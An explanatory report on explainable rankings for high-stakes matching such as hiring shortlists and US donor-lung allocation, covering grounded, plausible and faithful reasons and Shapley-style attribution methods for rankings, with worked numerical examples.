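# Explainable ranking for high-stakes matching: shortlists with readable reasons, and whether the reasons are true

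## What a shortlist with reasons is and who reads it

An explainable ranking is an ordered list of options with a written reason for each option's place. It can match people to jobs, patients to clinical trials or applicants to university places. The shortlist is the top part of the list, which somebody reads or acts on. The ranker is the procedure that orders the options. It may be a formula, a trained statistical model or a language model like those behind chatbots.

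Suppose a recruiter at a British retail chain has 290 applicants for one graduate post, the 2025 average for retail, consumer goods and tourism (Tyler, 2026, *The application explosion*). The average across all sectors was 140, up from 38 two decades earlier. The recruiter's screen shows five names. The first name has two sentences under it: "Three years of stock planning for a supermarket, with daily use of SQL. Available from January." The recruiter will telephone these five applicants and will probably never open the other 285 files. Both sentences may be true of the applicant but have nothing to do with why that name came first, and the recruiter cannot tell from the screen.

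### From applications to a shortlist

The system first collects the options. In hiring, these are the applicants who passed a few yes-or-no questions at the start. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), heard from more than 30 employers for its March 2026 report, *Recruitment rewired*. Some of them automatically filtered out applicants using questions about the right to work in the UK or a required qualification, which the chapter *Key findings* calls "kill questions".

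The software next extracts features, turning free text into values it can compare, such as years of experience or closeness to the required skills. A mistake here carries into every later step. The ranker then gives each applicant a score. According to the ICO's *Meaningful human involvement*, many recruitment tools produce a "fit" score from weights the recruiter has set for traits such as adaptability. A language model can also produce the score directly. In *Evaluating LLM Behavior in Hiring* (Hoffmann, Jouffroy and colleagues, 2026), Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash read a freelancer's profile beside a project description and rated the chance of a hire on a ten-point scale, with a brief explanation.

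The scores determine the order of applicants, but the employer chooses where to cut the list, either by fixing the number of interview places or by setting a threshold score below which nobody progresses. Tyler lists such thresholds among employers' responses to the rise in applications. Two applicants on either side of the cut may differ by a hundredth of a point, and only one of them gets an interview.

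The reasons can be written at different points in this sequence. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) prompts a model to justify its choice in one or two sentences before giving its answer. *A Co-design Study for Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender System Explanations* (Schellingerhout, Barile and Tintarev, 2023) adds the reasons afterwards, using one model to score the matches and then ChatGPT to summarise that model's weighted connections in plain prose. Only reasons written before the score could have influenced it, and the order alone does not prove that they did.

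The last step is human review. Computer Weekly reported that LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant gives evidence and reasoning for its selections and keeps a person in the loop. But the ICO frequently saw evidence that hiring managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of lower-scoring candidates, and it cites a survey of 1,000 British recruitment professionals in which 37% had automated rejections entirely. So someone reads the reasons for choosing the top candidates, but the reasons for excluding others, if the system writes any, may go unread.

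### Judging one, two or many at a time

*How Good are LLM-based Rerankers?* (Abdallah, Piryani and colleagues, 2025) compares 22 methods for reordering search results and describes three ways that rankers that read text can form their judgments.

Pointwise judging scores each item separately, so 290 applicants need 290 judgments. The workload is small, and the order in which applicants arrive has little effect. But the method depends on a score meaning the same thing for every applicant.

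In pairwise judging, a judge compares two items at a time and picks the better one or calls a tie. An item's score is the number of comparisons it wins, plus half a point for each tie. With 290 applicants there are 41,905 possible pairs, so practical systems compare only some of them, for instance by running a sorting algorithm and judging only the pairs needed for the sort.

In listwise judging, the model receives many items together and returns them in ranked order. If the list is too long for the model to take in at once, the usual remedy is to slide a window along it and reorder a few items at a time. Listwise judging is the method most sensitive to input order, so *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026), an audit of language models as résumé screeners, ran each set of four résumés in all 24 possible orders.

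The ranking method also limits which reasons can be true. If a pointwise ranker placed someone third, "stronger than most other applicants" cannot be the reason for the score, because the ranker scored each applicant separately. A pairwise ranker may have compared the same person with nine others and favored or rejected that person for different reasons each time, and a two-sentence explanation has to summarize all nine comparisons. After a listwise ranking, part of the explanation may be which other applicants were in the same window.

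### What makes a match high-stakes

A match is high-stakes when the result matters a great deal to somebody and is hard to reverse or replace. Recommending a film is low-stakes because a poor choice wastes only an evening. UK data protection law covers part of what "high-stakes" means here when it refers to decisions with "legal or similarly significant effects", a phrase the ICO applies to automated decisions in hiring.

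Clinical trials are a second case. If the software wrongly screens out a patient, that patient may lose access to a treatment, and if it wrongly admits one, that patient may be harmed. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026), which presents a trial-matching system called VERDICT, says that such a patient is owed the real reason and an account of what would change the answer. Trial eligibility criteria are written before any patient is screened and are usually more precise than job requirements, so a doctor can check the stated reason against the criterion and the patient's record.

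University admission falls somewhere between. Grades are easy to check, but personal statements are not. The number of places is fixed, so every applicant who moves above the cutoff pushes another below it, and someone who just misses may have to wait a year. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reports that recommender systems have spread into healthcare and education. Language models now let these systems attach a readable justification to each result.

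### Who reads the reasons

The recruiter with five names is a user, someone choosing among options who needs to see quickly which entries deserve attention and what to ask next. Schellingerhout and colleagues showed three formats of explanation to two job candidates, two recruiters and two company representatives. The candidates liked short texts and the company representatives liked graphs. The recruiters wanted longer texts, which gave them talking points for convincing both sides of the match. Two recruiters are too few to establish what recruiters in general prefer, but their motive matters because a text that helps win over a client is useful to a recruiter whether or not it describes the ranker correctly.

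A reviewer, such as an auditor, a compliance officer or a manager who doubts a result, reads the shortlist to check the system. *Explainable Multi-Stakeholder Job Recommender Systems* (2024) lists this kind of scrutiny as one purpose of explanations, along with reducing bias. The reviewer needs the entries below the cut as well as those above it, the criteria used, and ideally a way to rerun the ranker. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, a test of two recruitment platforms in early 2026, shows why rerunning it is useful. Campaigners set up ten identical job listings and sent the same CV to each under a different test name. The scores varied on both platforms, and on one they varied enough to make the difference between an interview and a rejection. A reviewer could not have detected this variation from a single score, however well it was explained.

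Roy and colleagues argue that when a manager waives a requirement for a candidate, the record should keep that exception separate from the assessment of the evidence. Otherwise, a reviewer who reads the record later cannot tell whether the candidate met the requirement or had it waived.

A rejected applicant also needs to know what decided their case, to correct an error or ask for a human review, and the law in some places requires this. Applicants often get very little. One case study in the ICO's *Transparency and safeguards* describes an employer whose privacy policy said screening "may be automated" and who told candidates nothing else before or after the decision. Employers also told the regulator that rejected candidates rarely queried decisions. The regulator could not explain why, but candidates have little to query if they receive no reason.

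The same person can hold more than one of these positions. A job seeker is a user when browsing recommended vacancies and a ranked person when they appear in a recruiter's list. The candidates in the interviews above were judging vacancies, so their preference for brevity is weak evidence of what rejected applicants want. Other parties have a stake even though they don't usually read the text beside a name. *De-centering the (Traditional) User* (2025) includes training providers and government among those affected by a system that recommends candidates.

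### Four candidates and two places

A small invented case makes the remaining definitions exact. An employer scores candidates from 0 to 1 on three criteria and gives skills a weight of 0.5, experience 0.3 and availability 0.2. The score is the weighted sum:

score = 0.5 × skills + 0.3 × experience + 0.2 × availability

| Candidate | Skills | Experience | Availability | Score | On the shortlist |
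|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.73 | Yes |
| B | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.72 | Yes |
| C | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.69 | No |
| D | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.65 | No |

The shortlist has two places, so the cut falls between B and C. For A, the sum is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.10.

Real rankers can behave much like a formula this simple. Hoffmann and colleagues paired 10,800 synthetic freelancer profiles with 16 project descriptions and found that a weighted sum of the profile attributes accounted for 90% of the variation in the language model's scores. Their profiles listed the attributes in structured fields, and a weighted sum may fit the scores of ordinary CVs less well.

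A driver is a factor that, when changed alone, changes an item's score, place or selection. Which of the three it changes can matter. For example, skills and availability both drive D's score, but of the two, only skills can get D an interview. Raising D's availability from 0.8 to 0.9 lifts D's score to 0.67 but leaves D fourth, and even a perfect 1.0 would only bring D level with C. Raising D's skills from 0.5 to 0.65 instead lifts D's score to 0.725, and D takes B's place on the shortlist.

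### Grounded, plausible, faithful

A reason is grounded if the documents given to the system support its factual statements. It is plausible if a reader finds it convincing. It is faithful if it names the drivers and gives each roughly the importance it had. A reason can have any one of these properties and lack another, as B's second place shows.

Suppose the reason given for B is "B has a degree from a leading university", and B's CV does list the degree. The reason is then grounded, and many recruiters would accept it. But the formula has no term for degrees. If the degree didn't affect the skills or experience values either, the reason is unfaithful, because deleting the degree from the CV would leave B's score at 0.72.

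A shortlist might give the reason "B led a team of twelve through a change of software." This is plausible, but it is ungrounded if B's CV mentions no such team. Language models easily invent fluent reasons like this. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) attributes the tendency to training on human-written text, which rewards answers that sound like a person's.

The reason "B ranks above C on experience alone; C is better on skills and on availability" is faithful, because experience puts B ahead by 0.12, while skills and availability together put C ahead by 0.09. A hiring manager who considers skills the main requirement might still suspect a mistake, so the faithful reason can be the least plausible of the three. A faithful reason can also be ungrounded. If the software counted two overlapping jobs twice, "B's long experience" did raise B's score, but the CV does not support it.

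The distinction between plausible and faithful explanations comes from research on language processing. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagined a judge reading a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend. They thought a plausible but unfaithful explanation might be the worst case, because the judge would mistake it for the model's reasoning. Usage varies. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, adds utility, meaning whether an explanation helps its reader reach a goal, as a separate quality. The VERDICT paper uses "grounding" for a rationale checked against the process that produced the decision, which is closer to faithfulness as defined here.

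### Testing faithfulness by changing the input

Anyone can see what drives a formula's results from its weights, but nobody can do this with a language model, so the practical test is to change something in the input and see whether the outcome changes. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* bases its measure on this test. If the stated reason a patient is ineligible is that the trial takes only stage IV cancer, then changing the record to stage IV should reverse the decision. If it does not, the decision did not depend on the stated condition.

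Researchers disagree about what such a test measures. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, argue that it looks only at outputs and so measures whether the model is consistent with itself. They compare a real test of faithfulness to a lie detector, which picks up internal signs that are harder to suppress. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (2024) replies that if changing an input shifts the model's output, then the model's reasoning does depend on that input in that context.

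The reply seems right within its limits, and it is enough for most readers of a shortlist. An applicant who wants to know whether two more years of experience would have led to an interview is asking about the model's behaviour. Being faithful to that behaviour is still weaker than fully accounting for the model's internal computation. Roy and colleagues, who found that models' decisions and justifications often diverge, make the same reservation about their own audit. Changing one factor at a time can also miss causes. If an applicant fails two kill questions, changing either answer alone still leaves them rejected, so neither counts as a driver, though each was enough to cause the rejection. Testers also find only the drivers that somebody thought to vary.

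## Rankings computed from visible criteria

With a weighted sum like the one that put A and B on the employer's shortlist, the arithmetic that produced the order also explains it. The gap between two candidates is their difference on each criterion, multiplied by its weight:

A − B = 0.5 × (0.9 − 0.7) + 0.3 × (0.6 − 0.9) + 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.5) = 0.10 − 0.09 + 0 = 0.01

A comes first because A leads on skills by slightly more than B leads on experience, while availability makes no difference. The reason "A has stronger skills" would be true but leave out how narrow the result was. If the employer moved 0.03 of weight from skills to experience, B would come first.

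A reason based on the terms of a score also depends on what the candidate is compared with. B's score consists of 0.35 for skills, 0.27 for experience and 0.10 for availability. Skills carries half the weight and is the largest term for all four candidates, so software that reported the largest term would give them all the same reason, including the two who were rejected. Compared with the average of the four, B gains 0.06 from experience and loses a little on the other two criteria. Shapley attribution, a general method for dividing a model's score among its features, gives the same figures for a weighted sum.

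### Giving each criterion its own curve

In a weighted sum, going from 0.1 to 0.2 on experience adds 0.03 to the score, and so does going from 0.8 to 0.9. An additive model drops this restriction by passing each feature through its own curve before adding:

score = f₁(skills) + f₂(experience) + f₃(availability)

A program can learn the curves from past cases. It might take pairs of applicants in which a recruiter preferred one, and adjust the curves until the preferred applicant usually has the higher total. Anyone can then plot each curve and read off a candidate's score, so the reason is still one number per feature.

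Suppose the employer's records led the program to flatten the experience curve above 0.6 and leave the other terms unchanged. B's 0.9 for experience would then contribute 0.18 instead of 0.27, lowering B's score to 0.63, and C, with 0.69, would get the second interview. B would need to be told that experience above 0.6 adds nothing to the score, because a list of weights wouldn't show this. The employer could also see if the curve dipped for very experienced people because the records held only a handful of them, and decide whether to remove the dip.

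### The US lung allocation score

The United States ranks patients for donor lungs with an additive model whose weights and curves are public. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) sets the policy under the federal Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA). When a donor becomes available, software gives each medically eligible patient a score out of 100, and the patient with the highest score gets the first offer. Until early 2023, the system first sorted patients into groups, such as those within 250 nautical miles who had the donor's blood type, and used a medical score only within each group. A patient just outside that distance could fall into a later group, no matter how ill they were.

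HRSA's *A Guide to Calculating the Lung Composite Allocation Score*, updated on May 7, 2026, gives the current components:

| Component | Maximum points |
|---|---|
| Medical urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 23.61 |
| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 23.61 |
| Under 18 when registered | 18.89 |
| Distance from donor hospital to transplant hospital | 15.00 |
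| Blood type | 4.72 |
| Antibodies that rule out some donors | 4.72 |
| Height | 4.72 |
| Having been a living organ donor | 4.72 |

Each component has its own curve. For urgency, if d is the number of days the patient can expect to live in the coming year without a transplant, then

points = 23.61 × (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

A drop from 350 expected days of life to 300 adds about 0.6 points, while a drop from 100 to 50 adds about 5.6. HRSA says the committee chose this curve to magnify differences among patients who may not be able to wait for another offer. Points for survival after a transplant follow a straight line. Patients who were under 18 at registration get the full 18.89 points, as many as an adult with about 24 days to live would get.

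The curves can matter more than the weights, as the latest revision of the score shows. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) describes the revision as raising the weight on distance from 10% to 15% and shrinking everything else in proportion. It also replaced the distance curve. Take two invented patients and a donor with blood type O. Patient P has type O, 100 expected days and a hospital 1,000 nautical miles from the donor. Patient Q has type A, 150 expected days and a hospital 400 nautical miles away. They are alike in every other respect, so the remaining terms cancel. Working through the old and new formulas gives P's lead over Q:

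| Term | Old score | New score |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency | +3.84 | +3.63 |
| Blood type | +4.70 | +4.44 |
| Distance | −1.25 | −9.00 |
| P's total lead | +7.29 | −0.93 |

P has less time and fewer compatible donors than Q but now ranks behind Q. The new weight alone would not have put P behind. If the old distance curve had been scaled to 15 points, P would have lost only 1.9 points for distance and would still have led by about six. The new curve is nearly flat up to 400 nautical miles and then falls steeply to 1,000, where a patient keeps only a quarter of the distance points. Someone who read only the published percentages would miss the change in the curve that reversed the order.

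The effect is also large on real match lists. Cleveland Clinic's *New Analysis Finds Geographical Differences in Access to Donor Lungs, Transplants* (2026) describes a study of 3,917 adult candidates in which researchers reran the lists under both versions of the score. They found that 23.9% of the candidates in the top ten under the old version fell out of it under the new one. Patients whose biology makes a match difficult, including those with blood type O, dropped more in the rankings than others.

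### Checking a place and setting the weights

Patients can estimate their own score with the *Lung CAS Calculator*, an official online sample calculator from the United Network for Organ Sharing (UNOS). It fills in missing medical values with defaults that policy sets, so the estimate is rougher when a patient leaves fields blank. Transplant programs can download an exact breakdown of points for each of their patients. While the score was still in development, its designers also published a dashboard where anyone could change the weights and watch a sample list reorder (Organ Donation Alliance, *Changes in Lung Allocation*, 2021).

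A patient's rank is harder to check than their score. It depends on the medical records of everyone else on the list, and it changes with each donor because distance counts. Researchers at Cleveland Clinic could rerun whole lists only because they had data from the national transplant registry. Organs also sometimes go to patients outside the computed order, a practice called allocation out of sequence. When that happens, a patient may know exactly why they ranked second but not why the fifth-ranked patient received the lungs.

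Out-of-sequence allocation prompted the revision. HRSA had found that it rose after the 2023 score took effect, and the OPTN's board hoped that shorter distances would simplify logistics and improve compliance. The board approved the change 30 to 2 as an emergency action on November 20, 2025, according to its minutes (OPTN, 2025). Its expert lung committee had unanimously expressed discomfort, partly because out-of-sequence allocation was already falling. The committee then voted 9 to 0, with three abstentions, that this version would be the most responsible one if the board decided it had to act immediately. In the committee's modeling, giving distance more than 15% of the weight was associated with more deaths on the waiting list.

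Because the points are public, opponents could object in precise terms. In a letter supported by 17 other patient groups, the Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) objected to moving points from blood type and short stature to travel, citing the committee's own modeling. The letter describes the committee as unanimously opposed but omits its conditional vote. Patients still had no say before the new score took effect in May 2026, and the public comment period ran until July. The change lapses after twelve months unless the board adopts it permanently. A transplant program can also ask a review board for an exception to an individual patient's score.

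### JobMatchAI and the narrator that cannot change the score

A lung patient who wants a reason has to make one out of eight numbers. Vyas, Chakraborty and Gupta (2026), in *JobMatchAI*, give that work to a language model. Their system ranks vacancies for a job seeker who uploads a résumé. It first collects vacancies by keyword, by similarity of meaning and through a map of related skills, in which knowing Kubernetes can match a request for "container orchestration". It removes vacancies that fail a fixed requirement, such as visa sponsorship. A weighted sum then orders the rest, using six factors scored from 0 to 1:

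| Factor | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Skill match | 0.35 |
| Experience | 0.25 |
| Location | 0.15 |
| Salary | 0.10 |
| Semantic similarity | 0.10 |
| Company fit | 0.05 |

Users can change the weights with sliders, and the list reorders immediately. Someone who cares most about pay can give salary the most weight, whereas a lung patient cannot change the weight given to distance. In the last step, the language model turns the six scores and the skill links behind them into a short paragraph. It does not receive the résumé or the vacancy.

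Vyas and colleagues claim that this model "can explain a ranking but cannot hallucinate a high one." The claim is true of the model's influence on the order, because the order exists before the model writes anything and the text does not feed back into the score.

The narrator can still describe the score badly. Vyas and colleagues checked 95 explanations written for 16 user profiles and found no unsupported claims, but 28 explanations did not mention the factor that had contributed most. Of the explanations for strong matches, 94% named that factor, compared with fewer than 60% for medium and weak matches. The count of 28 may be too high, because the check searched for keywords and could miss a paraphrase. Some omissions may also be harmless, since somebody asking why a vacancy ranked low mainly wants to know what pulled it down.

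The audit's test for weaknesses is also limited, because it checked whether explanations presented factors scoring below 0.5 as weaknesses, regardless of their weight. Under this test, a company-fit score of 0.4 counts as a weakness even though it lowers a vacancy's score by only 0.03 points, while a skill match of 0.6, which lowers it by 0.14, does not.

More serious errors occur before the narrator starts. On 45 labeled résumés, 94% of the skills that JobMatchAI's extractor reported were correct, but it found only 12% of the skills in the résumés. The skill match is the number of shared skills divided by the number of distinct skills on the vacancy's and applicant's lists, plus a bonus for related skills. Suppose a vacancy asks for four skills, the résumé shows exactly those four, and the extractor finds one. Ignoring the bonus, the skill match falls from 1 to 0.25, which lowers the vacancy's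 score by 0.26 points. The narrator will then report a weak skill match, which is faithful to the ranker but not grounded in the résumé.

Errors can also raise a score. Vyas and colleagues tried a looser extractor that found about half of the skills, but about a third of the skills it reported were wrong. They recommend moving in that direction because the ranking improved slightly. If the extractor wrongly adds Python to someone's profile, vacancies that ask for Python rise in the ranking, and the narrator receives Python as a matched skill. The paper's sample explanation refers to "verified expertise in Python and React", but "verified" means only that the software linked the same skill to both the person and the vacancy. Nobody has tested the person. So although the narrator cannot invent a high ranking, it can justify one with a skill the person may not have. JobMatchAI displays the extracted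 profile, so a careful user has a chance to correct it.

Semantic similarity is hard for even a careful user to interpret. The system compares two embeddings, lists of 384 numbers that a neural network has computed from the résumé and the vacancy. No reader can look up what any of those numbers means, so an explanation can report that the similarity was 0.8 but nothing more about it. The factor's weight of 0.10 is too small to make up for a poor match on the other criteria, but it can easily decide between close matches, and A led B by only 0.01.

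Embeddings also help determine which vacancies get scored. In tests on New York City job postings, the first hundred results of the combined search included 35% of the relevant vacancies, compared with 57% for keyword search alone. Vacancies missed at this stage get no factor scores and no stated reason.

### What a sum leaves out

In a plain sum, the value of one criterion cannot depend on another. An employer may think that experience counts only if it was in the right field, but the formula for A to D cannot express this. The lung score gives the same points for distance whatever the condition of the lungs. Neeraj Sinha, in a public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, proposed scoring each pairing of organ and patient instead, including how long the particular organ can tolerate a lack of blood supply. An additive model can include a few combinations of criteria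 as extra terms, and a reader can still plot each one. But eight features make 28 possible pairs, so including them all would bring the total to 36 terms, and few patients would read a reason that long.

A sum also lets strengths compensate for any weakness. A candidate with no relevant skills but perfect experience and availability would score 0.5 with the employer, not far behind D. The usual remedy is to apply fixed requirements before computing the sum, as JobMatchAI does. If the rules are complicated, a solver can determine who is eligible.

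Visible criteria can also act as proxies for traits such as age or sex, which the law restricts as grounds for decisions. Both survival predictions in the lung score use an adult's age, although it is not one of the score's eight components. In another comment on the same OPTN page, two directors of the lung transplant program at Tampa General Hospital objected that the weight on long-term survival already puts older patients with scarred lungs at a disadvantage. In hiring, a term for years of experience can count against parents who took time out of work. Vyas and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has audited JobMatchAI for bias against people with unconventional careers. Someone has to compare outcomes between groups to settle such questions, because reading the weights is not enough. The researchers at Cleveland Clinic made such a comparison and found that patients at western transplant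 centers had about 30% fewer donor lungs effectively available than patients in the Midwest.

### Whether readable rankers are less accurate

A common objection to simple formulas is that a more complex model would rank better. JobMatchAI provides one relevant measurement, comparing its weighted sum with the original order of the search results. On a scale from 0 to 1 that rises as relevant vacancies move toward the top of the first ten, the original order scored 0.780 and the weighted sum scored 0.810. The test used only 30 queries, and the uncertainty interval around each figure was about 0.20 wide, so the gain may be due to chance. The comparison also doesn't show how a less readable ranker would have done on the same vacancies, which is what the objection concerns.

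Vyas and colleagues tested two opaque models on a different task, choosing the better of two options in a job match. A small neural network trained for this task was right 70% of the time. A ready-made model that reads both texts together was right 30% of the time, worse than guessing. They did not test the weighted sum on this task, so here too they did not measure how much accuracy, if any, is lost by using a readable method.

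The weighted sum that reproduced 90% of the variation in Gemini's hiring scores suggests that, when profiles are already structured, an employer could replace the language model with a visible formula and get similar scores. The shortlist could still change, because the remaining 10% is enough to reorder candidates whose scores differ by a hundredth of a point. The formula's agreement with Gemini also doesn't show that either one identifies the right people to hire.

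For donor lungs, accuracy applies to the two survival predictions, which together carry 47 of the 100 points. HRSA warns on its calculator page that the tool cannot accurately predict how long any patient will live. How much one patient's youth should count against another's urgency is a value judgment, and there is no correct order of patients to test it against. Results can still be compared over time. *Improving equity of access/transparency in organ allocation* (2026), a review of early studies, reports higher transplant rates and fewer deaths on the waiting list since the points system replaced the groups. The older system also used published rules, so the improvement is evidence for a better formula but doesn't show how an opaque model would have performed.

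## Attributing a ranking to features after the fact

When a ranker is opaque, researchers can rerun it on altered inputs and use the changes in its output to calculate a number for each feature, called its attribution. This can take hundreds or thousands of runs.

Anyone attributing a ranking to features first has to choose whether to explain the candidates' scores or their ranks, because a feature can change a score without changing a rank, as D's availability did. If the employer ranking A to D added 0.2 points for a work permit and all four candidates had one, every score would rise by 0.2 and the order would stay the same. The permit would help explain A's score but not why A came first.

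*RankingSHAP* (Heuss, de Rijke and Anand, 2024) tests this with a small hiring ranker. The ranker adds up a candidate's skills, experience and grades, then multiplies the total by 0.1 if the candidate fails the job's minimum requirements. On a list where everyone met the requirements, an ordinary attribution of the scores still gave the requirements credit. The paper's own method, which attributes the order, gave the requirements almost none.

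A feature with a small weight can also determine the order. *ShaRP* (Pliatsika, Fonseca and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of eight college applicants whose score is 40% grades, 40% test results and 20% essay. Sorting them by essay alone produces the same top four, in the same order, as sorting by the full score. For six of the eight, grades and test results add up to the same total, so only the essay can separate them.

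### Dividing the credit

Most current methods borrow a rule that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for dividing a group's earnings among its members. The members join one at a time, and each is credited with whatever the total gains on their arrival. Averaging over every possible order of joining gives each member's share. With features as the members, the share of feature i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

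Here n is the number of features, and the sum runs over every set S of features that leaves out i. The value v(S) measures the ranker's output when it has real information only on the features in S. The fraction is the proportion of joining orders in which exactly the features in S come before i.

Shapley's rule is the only one that satisfies four axioms together. The shares add up to the total (efficiency), interchangeable features get equal shares (symmetry), and a feature that never changes anything gets zero (dummy). When two games are combined, each feature's share is the sum of its shares in the separate games (additivity).

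The formula leaves open what v should measure. SHAP, the standard software for approximating these shares, normally uses a model's score for one case. RankingSHAP instead values a set of features by how well it reproduces the full order. It hides the remaining features by giving every candidate the same substitute values, ranks everyone again and compares the new order with the original using Kendall's tau:

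τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

Two identical orders have a tau of 1, and an order and its reverse have a tau of −1.

### The four candidates again

For candidates A to D, the substitute values are the pool averages, which are 0.725 for skills, 0.7 for experience and 0.625 for availability. The four candidates make six pairs, and a tied pair counts as zero.

| Features the ranker sees | Resulting order | Value (tau) |
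|---|---|---|
| None | All tied | 0 |
| Skills | A, C, B, D | 0.667 |
| Experience | B, D, A, C | 0 |
| Availability | D, C, then A and B tied | −0.833 |
| Skills and experience | A, B, C, D | 1 |
| Skills and availability | A, C, B, D | 0.667 |
| Experience and availability | D, B, C, A | −0.667 |
| All three | A, B, C, D | 1 |

Skills adds 0.667 when it joins first, 1 when it joins after experience, 1.5 after availability and 1.667 after both. With three features, the weights for these cases are 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 and 1/3:

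skills = 0.667/3 + 1/6 + 1.5/6 + 1.667/3 = 1.19

The same calculation gives 0.19 for experience and −0.39 for availability. The three add up to 1, the difference between the value of all the features and the value of none.

Availability gets a negative number even though the employer's formula rewards it. The two most available candidates, C and D, finished last, so ranking by availability alone almost reverses the list. Adding availability after experience lowers the value from 0 to −0.667, while adding it after skills, or last, changes nothing. The negative number means that availability worked against this particular order, so a recruiter would be wrong to tell any candidate that they were marked down for availability.

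### Why one person missed the shortlist

C came third and wants to know why C missed the shortlist, which a number for the whole list can't explain. ShaRP hides only C's features, leaves the other three candidates as they are, and uses C's rank as the value. It replaces hidden features with values drawn from other candidates, but this example uses the pool averages instead. C's skills then raise C's rank by 1.17 places and C's availability raises it by 0.17, while C's experience lowers it by 1.33. These effects cancel out because a candidate with average values would also have come third.

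So availability helped C slightly, although its attribution for the whole list is negative. For this reason, Pliatsika and colleagues argue that whole-list methods don't suit hiring or lending, where each person needs an explanation. Heuss and colleagues suggest that RankingSHAP could also use a single item's position as its value, but their method would still hide the same features for everybody. ShaRP can also use presence in the top k as the value, which is closer to what an applicant near the cutoff wants to know.

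Explanations of score and rank also differ on real data. Pliatsika and colleagues applied ShaRP to a ranking of 189 American computer science departments by publications in four areas. Texas A&M ranked 34th. Interdisciplinary research contributed most to its score, but systems research contributed most to its rank. Its theory publications lowered its score relative to the average department but slightly improved its rank. A few very productive departments pull the average score up, so more than 70% of departments fall below it, while the average rank is always in the middle of the list.

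Exact calculation is slow because n features make 2ⁿ sets. JobMatchAI's six factors would need only 64, but 46 features, the number in one standard search benchmark, would need about 70 trillion. ShaRP's exact calculation took about 33 minutes per person for a ranking of 3,546 people by ten features. Sampling and reusing earlier results cut this to about nine seconds with little loss of accuracy.

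### EXS, Rank-LIME and RankSHAP

An older approach uses a simple model to approximate the opaque model near one input. LIME, introduced in 2016, makes many altered copies of the input, records how the opaque model classifies each one, and fits a linear model to the results. The linear model's coefficients are the attributions.

*EXS* (Singh and Anand, 2018) adapts LIME to search engines. It deletes random words from one document to make 2,000 altered copies, then has the ranker score them. LIME needs a probability that each copy is relevant, which EXS derives from the ranker's output in one of three ways: by checking whether the copy still scores above a threshold set at the kth document's score, by comparing the copy's score with the top score, or by computing 1 − rank/k. EXS explains why document A ranks above document B by setting the threshold at B's score. It explains a whole list by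 adding up the word coefficients from each document near the top. For the query "rail strikes", Singh and Anand found that words such as "walkouts" and "unrest" counted in a document's favor. They offered no systematic evaluation.

*Rank-LIME* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2023) extends the approach to whole lists. It alters word counts across the query and its documents, then fits a linear model to the resulting rankings rather than to one document's label.

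Chowdhury, Zick and Allan (2024), in *RankSHAP*, returned to Shapley's formula but changed the value. They use NDCG, the usual quality score for search results, which gives more credit for putting relevant items near the top:

NDCG = Σ relⱼ / log₂(j + 1), divided by the same sum for the best possible order

Here relⱼ is the relevance of the item in position j.

| Method | What it changes | What it measures | Axioms its designers claim |
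|---|---|---|---|
| EXS | Words in one document | The altered document's score or rank against the others | None |
| Rank-LIME | Word counts across the query and documents | How well a linear model reproduces the altered orders | None |
| RankingSHAP | The same features for every item | Kendall's tau with the original order | All four of Shapley's |
| RankSHAP | The same words in the query and every document | NDCG | Ranking versions of Shapley's |

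Heuss and colleagues state that RankingSHAP inherits SHAP's axioms, whereas the RankSHAP paper marks RankingSHAP as failing all four. Much of this conflict arises because the two papers measure different things. The attributions for A to D add up correctly when the total is in tau, but they don't add up to a change in NDCG, which they weren't designed to do.

One of the RankSHAP paper's objections seems mistaken. The paper suggests that a feature with no influence could still get credit, because adding it changes the number of pairs tau compares. But tau compares pairs of candidates, and a new column for shoe size adds no candidates. If the ranker ignores shoe size, every order in the table stays the same and shoe size gets zero credit.

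For a shortlist, the choice of value matters more than this dispute. If the four candidates' scores stand in for relevance, the reversed order D, C, B, A has a tau of −1 but an NDCG of 0.97, because the scores are so close. That reversal would matter little to someone searching the web, but here A and B would miss out on interviews. NDCG also needs a relevance figure for each item, which in hiring would mean already knowing who is suitable. Chowdhury and colleagues use the ranker's own scores as relevance where necessary. They warn that if relevance comes from clicks instead, the explanation can absorb biases in the click records.

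### What the evaluations measured

Chowdhury and colleagues tested whether word attributions could rebuild a ranking. They added up the attributions of the words in each document, sorted the documents by the total and compared the result with the original order using tau, which they call fidelity. These are the results for a ranker that uses the language model BERT, on questions from Bing users:

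| Method | Ten documents | 100 documents |
|---|---|---|
| RankSHAP | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| RankingSHAP | 0.45 | 0.28 |
| Rank-LIME | 0.41 | 0.23 |
| EXS | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Random numbers | 0.12 | −0.12 |

A tau of 0.59 means about 80% of pairs came out in the right order, and 0.39 means about 70%. Fidelity falls as lists get longer, so it would probably be lower still for a pool of 290 applicants.

High fidelity doesn't guarantee a good explanation. If the employer multiplies each candidate's values by the attributions 1.19, 0.19 and −0.39 and sorts by the total, the order is A, B, C, D, which matches the real ranking perfectly. But the attribution for availability is negative, so if D became more available, D's total would fall even though D's score under the real formula would rise.

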